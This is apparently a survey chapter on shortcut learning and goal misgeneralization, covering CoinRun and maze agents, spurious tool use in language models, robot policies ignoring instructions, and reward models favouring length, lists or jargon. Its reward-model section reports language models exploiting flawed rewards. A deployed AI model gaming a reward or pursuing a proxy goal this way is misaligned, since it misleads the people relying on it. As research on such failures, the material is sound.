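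An RL agent that learns from its own play is better protected against this mistake than one that learns from someone else's games, because it sees what its own actions lead to. An agent that learns from someone else's games can also go wrong because it sees too little. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) trained agents on the games of an expert Pong player, but hid the top and left side of the screen from them, including the opponent. The expert tends to hit the ball to the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. An agent that can't see the opponent sees only that center shots win points, so it overrates them.

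Their method, Causal DQN, assumes the worst about everything the recordings don't show. For a single shot, the lowest value of action x that is consistent with the recordings is

P(x) · r + (1 − P(x)) · a

where P(x) is how often the expert chose x in situations that look the same to the learner, r is the average reward that followed, and a is the lowest possible reward. Suppose the expert plays a center shot 20% of the time and always wins the point. An ordinary learner values the shot at 1. If a lost point counts as −1, the cautious value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. A shot toward the edge that the expert plays 80% of the time, with an average reward of 0.5, has a cautious value of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2. The cautious learner therefore prefers the edge.

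Li and colleagues report that Causal DQN beat standard DQN on twelve Atari games with hidden information of this kind. But in Pong, standard DQN also failed when it played the covered game itself, without recordings, so the covered screen, rather than the false association, must have caused some of its trouble. SCoBots did well without seeing the opponent, but they could still follow the ball across the whole court.

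## Agents that learn the wrong goal

Pong agents that had followed the opponent's paddle could barely play when researchers hid the opponent, but the agents that ran past the coin kept their skills and pursued the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of this second failure, called goal misgeneralization, in deep RL. The paper distinguishes it from capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. Unlike a reward hacker, an agent with the wrong goal scores badly on the same reward that trained it.

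### Agents and devices

By their definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new setting and its behavior there is better explained as the pursuit of some other reward than as the output of an unoptimized policy. To make "better explained" precise, Langosco and colleagues use an existing framework that calls goal-directed policies agents and unoptimized ones devices. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a policy did in one run. The agent mixture and the device mixture each give τ a probability:

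p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over possible rewards R. Each term multiplies the prior weight of R, η_agt(R), by the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. The second sum does the same for devices d, which are fixed rules for acting. The policy counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its runs in the new setting.

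Suppose a mouse walks ten steps straight to a corner. It could be heading for any of 100 squares, all equally likely beforehand, and an agent makes the expected move 90% of the time. The corner alone contributes 0.9¹⁰/100 ≈ 0.0035 to the agent mixture. If the only device picks one of four directions at random, the device mixture is 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.000001, so the path τ is more than 3,000 times as probable under the agent mixture. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each reward R is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R). This makes the corner the likely goal, even if the cheese is somewhere else.

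Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on scripted runs in a 20-by-20 grid. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation.

| Scripted behavior | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders unless it happens on a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
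| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition separates the wrong goal in the second row from the capability failure in the third. But the agents in the table were not trained networks, and the mixtures quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments. In the video games below, the researchers judged the agents' goals by watching what they did. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward.

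In their 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. Otherwise, the low reward might only reflect a lack of skill. Their definition is not limited to RL.

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that are necessary, but not sufficient, for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in a new setting, or the agent will memorize sequences of actions. Second, there must be a proxy reward that correlates with the intended one in training but not in the new setting. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result. If two objectives have the same best policies throughout training but diverge elsewhere, a training method that can return any capable agent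 with the best training performance may return one that pursues the wrong objective. How likely this is depends on the method's inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor proxies that use simpler features or are obtained more often than the intended reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns points, 10 of them, only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the dangers but generally ignored the coin.

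Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and a larger share reduced it further. The researchers didn't test any share between 0 and 2%, so the result doesn't show how few such levels would have been enough.

Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment and varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. The training levels therefore only had to break the link between the coin and the end of the level, without covering every position the coin might later have.

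An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often, so its score has to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that moved right at random and sometimes jumped. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agent was looking for coins. The trained agent avoids monsters and holes that stop the random policy, so it gets further and passes more coins. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

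A better baseline would be an agent with the same skills that cannot see the coin. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their trained agent, and its reward hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline and found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that ignored it completely, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a method from their company, Aligned AI, that needs no rewards from the new levels. It compares images from 50 new levels with the training data and produces two candidate rewards, which here corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the end. A person picks one, and the agent trains on it. This agent collected 71.70% of the coins. When the agent instead pursued the average of both rewards, with no person choosing, it collected 65.42%. The method is proprietary, so other researchers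 can't easily check how well it would work on other tasks.

### A corner, a gem and too many keys

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated three other kinds of proxy in mazes. In the first maze, an agent playing a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, so the corner no longer always marked the cheese's location. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

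In the second, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on location to find it. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training did not distinguish between those goals.

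In Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the main difficulty. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

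An agent with the wrong goal can do worse than one with no goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order and had learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalized repeatedly. It did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its own past rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which usually does little harm.

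An agent can also cause the change in conditions itself. In another of their games, the agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games nearly always had monsters around during training. In 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, which made them miss apples. Training on 100-step games fixed this.

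Shah and colleagues found the sphere-following behavior in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. But they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the collection is weak evidence of how common the failure is.

### "Move right" or "move to the wall"

In training, the CoinRun agents went to the end of the level, where the coin was next to a wall. They could have learned any of several goals, such as moving right or reaching the wall. To distinguish between these two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Every time the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right (n = 114). "Move right" therefore describes the policy better than "move to the wall".

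PPO, the algorithm used here, jointly trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, but the two learned different proxies. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, and the actor then moved the agent away from that point.

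The critic had learned to value an unreliable proxy for the coin, and the actor had learned an unreliable proxy for what the critic valued. Correcting the critic might therefore not be enough, because an actor could still learn the wrong goal from a critic that valued the coin correctly.

### Testing the word "goal"

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested whether a maze network always heads for the corner where the cheese was during training. They used one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese always in the 5 by 5 squares at the upper right. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so describing its goal as the corner would give the wrong prediction in most of them.

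A statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would go for the cheese. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for path length. The mouse seems to go for cheese that is close to it on the screen, even if walls make the route long.

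Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that it represented the cheese's position, even though it had seemed to ignore the cheese. About halfway through, 11 of 128 channels (grids of internal values) responded to that position. Replacing their values with values from a maze where the cheese was in a different place changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 values at that layer often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese was more effective, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

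The apparent preference for color over shape also turned out to depend on which colors were used. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the original images for the network made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained over 1,000 agents. Most agents trained on a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many agents chose the line when it was green instead of red.

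This happens because computers store an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can find a yellow line through either the red or green channel. On a black background, a yellow gem appears in the green channel but a red line doesn't, so an agent that relies on the green channel will go to the gem. When the researchers offered a red line and a green line, agents that differed only in their random seed split about evenly between the two.

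This accounts for part of the behavior. An agent's choice between the two lines explained just over half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). Some agents also behaved unlike all the others. For example, only one of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

There is better evidence for stable preferences in a later experiment. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object with a certain color and shape. Most of them then trained on a second object. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and gave every object a score s for that agent, so that

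P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

For 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. No set of scores could reproduce choices that went in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, so the agents' choices were mostly consistent. Training had not required this consistency, since these agents had only seen one object at a time.

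Shape usually influenced these preferences more than color did. The yellow gem result was the opposite, so neither experiment supports a general rule about which feature agents prefer. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one, which resembles gradient starvation. Brown and Young then built a model with 57 fitted values that predicted preferences from an agent's training history. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. They also trained each agent with only one random seed, so some of the individual preferences could be accidents, given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about seeds.

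### What the shortcut description leaves out

Saying that the agent used position instead of the coin fully describes the CoinRun failure as a shortcut. This description explains why the agent did well in training, why an i.i.d. test would not have exposed the problem and why a few randomly placed coins helped, without assuming that the agent has a goal.

Describing an agent as having learned a shortcut doesn't specify what it does once the shortcut fails. It might freeze, wander or carry on competently. Suppose an agent trains in a fixed maze, always starting in the same square, with the reward always in the same corner. It could memorize the route or learn to reach the corner from anywhere, and either shortcut would earn a perfect training score. If it then starts from a different square, an agent that memorized the route gets lost, while one that learned to reach the corner still gets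 there. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) write that shortcut learning usually concerns a shortcut policy, while goal misgeneralization concerns a shortcut reward.

Demonstrations don't always show whether an agent learned the wrong goal or failed to learn the skills it needed. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case where the goal was always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava never moved. The policy was a readable decision tree, which showed that the agent had learned to solve only that layout. But because the layout was fixed, the agent had little reason to learn flexible skills, so this could be a capability failure instead.

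Saying that a system has a goal can also add no information. Shah and colleagues say that behavior is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. They therefore suggest that the pneumonia network discussed earlier had the goal of detecting the hospital. But a classifier gives one answer and stops, so calling this a goal doesn't help predict anything more than saying that the network used the hospital as a cue. The word is more useful for a system that acts over many steps and can find a way around obstacles. Even "move right" is a borderline case, because the agent that passed through the wall had no destination, and a simple habit of running right and jumping over things would produce much the same behavior.

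### Why the proxy comes first

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) examined when agents learn a proxy. The agent was a mouse on an open grid of 11 by 11 squares, one of which held cheese. In one run, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the games and in a random square in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top left region but passed through the cheese if it could on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese.

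Between these stages, the agent's regret dropped sharply. Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. At the same time, a measure of the policy's complexity rose. This is what the researchers had predicted from a theory of an idealized learner, which favors whichever policy has the lower value of

nG + λ log n

where n is the number of games seen, G the regret and λ the complexity. A simple policy with more regret can win at first, but the nG term eventually dominates. The switch comes at the n for which n / log n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret.

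Suppose that going to the cheese is 10 units more complex than going to the corner and has 0.01 less regret. The idealized learner then switches to the cheese after about 9,100 games. If the levels that expose the corner policy are ten times rarer, the difference in regret is 0.001 and the switch comes after about 117,000 games. The theory offers a reason why an agent might still be pursuing the proxy when training ends. Elliott and colleagues have not established how closely the idealized learner matches gradient descent, so these figures illustrate the theory and don't predict how long real training takes.

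### Training where regret is greatest

If the revealing levels are too rare, one remedy is to make training seek them out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if a policy can be ideal for the proxy but clearly worse than the best possible by the true reward. The regret of policy π in level θ is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

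min_π max_θ G(π; θ)

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops when the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible could leave the mouse still going to the corner. An adversary that chooses the levels with the most regret would pick only from that 1%, where the mouse may lose nearly all of the available return.

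Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. If distinguishing levels make up at most a share ε of training, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere has an average return within ε of the best. But a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible has a return within ε of the best on any mix of the possible levels. The second result assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels and that the policy can observe everything relevant about its current level.

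The researchers tested the idea in three mazes based on those of Langosco and colleagues: cheese in the corner, cheese on a dish (where the proxy is to go to the dish) and Keys and Chests. One regret-based method stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and replayed them. A second method, ACCEL, also made edited copies of those levels. To estimate regret, some runs used the true best return for each level, which the researchers computed by solving the maze. The others used the highest return the agent had achieved on that level, which is more realistic because designers usually don't know the true maximum.

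Ordinary training led to the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so the share needed varies between environments. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked with less. ACCEL with the true best returns worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

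Without any distinguishing levels, the adversary had nothing to find. ACCEL could still succeed if its edits created such levels, for example by moving the cheese to a random square, but this requires the designers to provide an editor that changes the right thing. Even successful methods sometimes left positions where the agent failed to get the cheese, and regret-based training took about twice as long.

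In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own best scores. High scores are hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests. If the agent has never scored well in a level, the estimated regret is low, even though a better policy would score much higher. The adversary therefore did not select the levels the agent most needed to train on.

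Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret also fails, because the lowest returns come from mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No policy can earn any reward in these mazes, so the agent learns nothing from them. Their regret is zero, so a regret-based adversary soon discards them.

Minimax-regret training also requires a way to train in the rare levels, such as a simulator, and a reward that is correct in them. Designers are least likely to have checked the reward in unusual situations. If it is wrong there, the adversary may concentrate training on the levels where the agent can learn to exploit the error.

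## Robots and language models that act on irrelevant cues

Tests like those that moved the cheese or the coin also work outside games. Researchers have applied them to language models that use tools and to robots that follow written instructions.

### A label that triggers a web search

A language model with tools can search the web for a fact or run a short program to compute a number, and developers often use RL to teach it when to use each. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant text in the prompt could come to control that choice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions, where a search helps, and 500 math problems, where a Python program helps. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

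In each run, they added one cue to every factual question and left the math problems unchanged. The cue was a label that looked like a web index entry, the tag "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these indicates whether a question needs a search. They then tested the trained model on math problems with and without the cue, using problems from the training collection (DeepMath) and an easier one (GSM8K). The table shows how often the model searched the web.

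| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| "REFERENCE" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

Models trained without a cue searched at most 3.9% of the time in the same tests. The web index label lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on DeepMath and 1.4 on GSM8K, because the model could ignore what it found and still solve the problem. Anyone who graded only the final answers would have missed the searching. The model gains no reward from searching, unlike a coding agent that games its tests, so this is a case of following the wrong cue.

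The effect depended on how reliably the cue accompanied factual questions. With the answer-tag instruction, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 percentage points when all training examples that carried it were factual. The increase was 12.1 points when 90% were factual, 11.7 at 80% and zero at 70%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the shortcut largely disappears below about 80%. The exact threshold is uncertain because they tested it for one cue, with one 30-step training run at each level.

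The reverse experiment did not produce a shortcut. Yang and colleagues added code-like cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the math problems, but these cues did little to make the model run Python on factual questions. They attribute the difference to competence. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on math stayed between 45% and 50%. However, the model could already solve about 90% of the GSM8K problems before this training, so "improvement" may be a better word than "competence". RL strengthens behavior that earns more reward than the alternatives, so if using Python earned little extra reward, training would have done little to link Python to a cue.

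The cue's meaning also mattered. When the researchers put the code-like cues on the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, searches on math problems rose by at most 3.5 points. Labels that already suggest the web are probably easier to connect with searching, which makes them more available features in the sense used earlier.

Yang and colleagues then changed the reward to

r − 0.5n

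where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of tool calls that a second language model judged unnecessary. A correct answer with one needless search now earns 0.5 instead of 1. The cue's effect on searching fell to 0.3 points or less, with no general loss of accuracy. They report this result only for math problems, where the model never needs to search, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches.

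### Why robot data contains shortcuts

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations. Because it learns by imitation, it can make the same mistake as the driving program that braked when the dashboard light came on.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three robot policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, and all three tried to pick up a coke can. The policies had trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes assembled from separately recorded datasets. The spoon task came from one of these datasets and the can task from another.

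Xing and colleagues blame two properties of the collection. Each dataset has little variety, and the datasets hardly overlap, so the background or viewpoint can reveal which dataset a scene belongs to and therefore which tasks are likely. To make this precise, let u be what the robot needs to know, such as the instruction and the object's position, and let v be something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. Suppose there are two equally large datasets that share no values of u or v, and that u and v are independent within each. Then

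2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and I is mutual information, the number of bits learned about one variable by knowing the other. C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two datasets. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. If each dataset has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the ratio is 1/3.

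In both cases, the viewpoint reveals exactly one bit of information, which is the dataset the scene belongs to. Variety makes that bit a smaller part of what the robot needs to know, because the viewpoint no longer determines which of the four tasks to do. Removing the bit altogether requires overlap between the datasets, such as filming the same tasks equally often from both sets of viewpoints.

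Simulated experiments supported this analysis. Varying the viewpoints more within each dataset, or moving the two sets of viewpoints closer together, reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three models tested. But when the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own, one model's success on new combinations fell to zero, because every viewpoint now identified a single task.

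Xing and colleagues also trained π0, a widely used VLA, on a real robot arm with two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, π0 succeeded 20% of the time, and its shortcut score, which people assigned on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.6. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0, although none of the new demonstrations showed either original task from the other task's viewpoint. This supports the explanation, but they did not identify which cues policies use after training on the full collection.

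### The crossing test

*When Listening Becomes Easier* measures the shortcut by crossing instructions and visual cues. Let T_A and T_B be the instructions for two tasks, and Z_A and Z_B the irrelevant cues that accompany them. Training contains only the pairs

(T_A, Z_A) and (T_B, Z_B)

and the test uses only

(T_A, Z_B) and (T_B, Z_A)

In the first test pair, the robot attempts task A if it follows the instruction and task B if it follows the scene. The shortcut rate is the percentage of crossed episodes in which the robot attempts the task associated with the cue.

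In one experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a bowl from one of two places, and the cue was the camera's viewpoint. An episode counted as a shortcut if the gripper, when it first closed, was nearer to the wrong bowl. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Model | Success on training pairs | Success on crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
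| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of zero, but it completed only 10% of the crossed tasks. It usually failed without going for the wrong bowl. Shortcut rates should be reported with success rates, because a robot that did nothing would also have a shortcut rate of zero.

All the models trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone can't explain the differences. Changing SmolVLA's backbone, the pretrained vision-language model inside it, was enough to produce shortcuts. The backbone with the best general benchmark scores led to a high shortcut rate.

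The cue's strength mattered on a real robot too. The robot had to place a cup on the left or right, and during training the cup's color corresponded to the side. In the crossed test, SmolVLA with the older backbone took the shortcut in 17.5% of episodes. The rate rose to 100% when one of the tasks also had a blue towel in the background during training. Each figure comes from one trained model.

The paper also tests a remedy called task scrubbing, which trains the visual part of the model to make the task hard to identify from the image. It cut π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success on crossed pairs to 48%. A simple classifier could still identify the task from the scrubbed model's image features, so the cue was still present even though the model had stopped acting on it. Scrubbing was less reliable for π0.5, where one of three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about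 90%.

### Robots without a planted cue

The cues in those experiments were deliberate, but ordinary robot benchmarks contain similar ones. In a pilot experiment in *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that had them. The scenes in training and testing were so similar that a model could usually guess the task from the picture.

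Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found the same in published models that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. When the models were given no instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 69.1%, and π0.5's from 96.9% to 51.7%. Both scored about 10% on the group of tasks that share one scene, where the picture can't reveal the task.

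Guessing the usual task is sensible when there is no instruction, but doing it despite a different instruction is a more serious failure. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 a new, feasible instruction in a familiar scene, it completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9% of the time. Difficulty performing new tasks can't fully explain this, because removing the old task's object from one set of scenes raised the average success rate of three models from 20% to 40%.

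A robot can also respond to the instruction and still use a shortcut. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the requested object and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six vision-language-action models almost always reached for the place where the object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, found the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. A second test left the scene unchanged but requested a different object in it. Three models reached for the location associated with the scene's original task, so they were following the scene. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 reached for the place where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes, because they had learned to match an object's name to a location. A crossing test would count this as following the instruction as long as the object stayed in its usual place.

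π0.5 seems to know where the moved object is, since the part of the network that processes the object's name attends to the new position. Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction reaches the robot's actions. They used a stricter count, by which the unaltered model reached the object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route from words to actions raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route. That route was therefore almost unnecessary in familiar scenes, and it pulled the arm to the wrong place in changed ones.

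### Reward models that favor length or style

Many qualities of a written answer, such as helpfulness, have no automatic test. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict the choice. If x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the other one, the margin is

m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)

where R is the model's score. Training lowers log(1 + exp(−m)), the logistic loss from the two-weight model, so the same reasoning applies. If people's preferred answers also tend to be longer or to contain more lists, the reward model can lower its loss by scoring those features.

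RL then trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. When the reward model relies on the wrong cue, it gives wrong scores that the language model can learn to exploit. For example, length may have been only a weak clue to quality among the ordinary answers used to train the reward model, but RL can produce much longer answers than those.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. In one question-answering task, training increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. For technical questions, 53% remained, so length was not always the main factor. They also trained a model with a reward based only on length. Its answers beat the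 original model's in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a model trained with the learned reward. However, language models judged these comparisons and may themselves favor long answers.

Researchers test which cues a reward model uses by changing an answer's style while keeping its content. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit the preferred answer by shortening repetitive text, removing headings and lists, or making the tone more neutral. They then compare the original margin m, which is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's, with the margin after the edit, m′. The model's counterfactual sensitivity to an example is the average of |m − m′| over the edits, plus a penalty for each edit that makes m′ negative. For example, if the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other scores 1.2, and removing the bullet points lowers the first score to 1.0, the margin falls from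 0.8 to −0.2. The model now prefers the other answer, though only the formatting has changed.

Liu and colleagues recompute this sensitivity during training and give sensitive examples less weight. On the hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model only reached chance level. The method also relies on edits that don't change the quality of an answer, but a list sometimes makes an answer better.

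Human judgments help to show whether a model's preference is a shortcut or one that people share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and asked people and models to choose. Reward models and people both strongly preferred lists, and they disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. They disagreed more than half the time when the feature was vagueness or jargon. In the reward models' training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had it. A slight imbalance in the data may therefore be enough to create a strong preference in the model, though correlations don't prove the cause.

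The direction of a bias can also change. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that an older reward model favored wordy answers, while several newer ones penalized them, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that ordinary reward models gave longer answers to math problems lower scores. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their models were also biased against expressed uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

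A penalty on length can therefore have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added one during RL, and the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. RL without the penalty caused neither change. They conclude that the model switched to confidence, another cue that the reward model favors. The penalty may also have directly caused some of these changes, since a shorter answer leaves less room for reasoning and for expressing doubt.

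### From small experiments to deployed systems

Planting a cue lets researchers establish cause and effect, but it doesn't show how often real training data contains an equally strong cue. A large and varied set of prompts may contain few cues reliable enough to produce the tool shortcut. A developer could still create such a cue by accident, for instance by taking all the search questions from a source with its own format. The link with learning progress suggests that more training could strengthen such shortcuts, but Yang and colleagues tested only one small model and trained it only briefly.

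The robot results carry over better in one respect, because Fang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found shortcuts in published models without planting any. Broad pretraining had not prevented these shortcuts. However, the models had all been fine-tuned on LIBERO, where each scene usually comes with very few tasks. A robot trained in many homes, with many tasks in each, might be less likely to learn to ignore its instructions, but these studies don't show how it would behave.

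OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers with those words higher than other answers to the same problem. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, and creature words had apparently become a sign of that style. OpenAI doesn't explain how it computed the reward, so the scores may not have come from a reward model of the kind described above.

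The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere. During training, the creature words also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI had also used its models' answers as examples for later training, and found that many of them mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5, which started training before OpenAI had discovered the cause, mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

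## Finding a shortcut and reducing reliance on it

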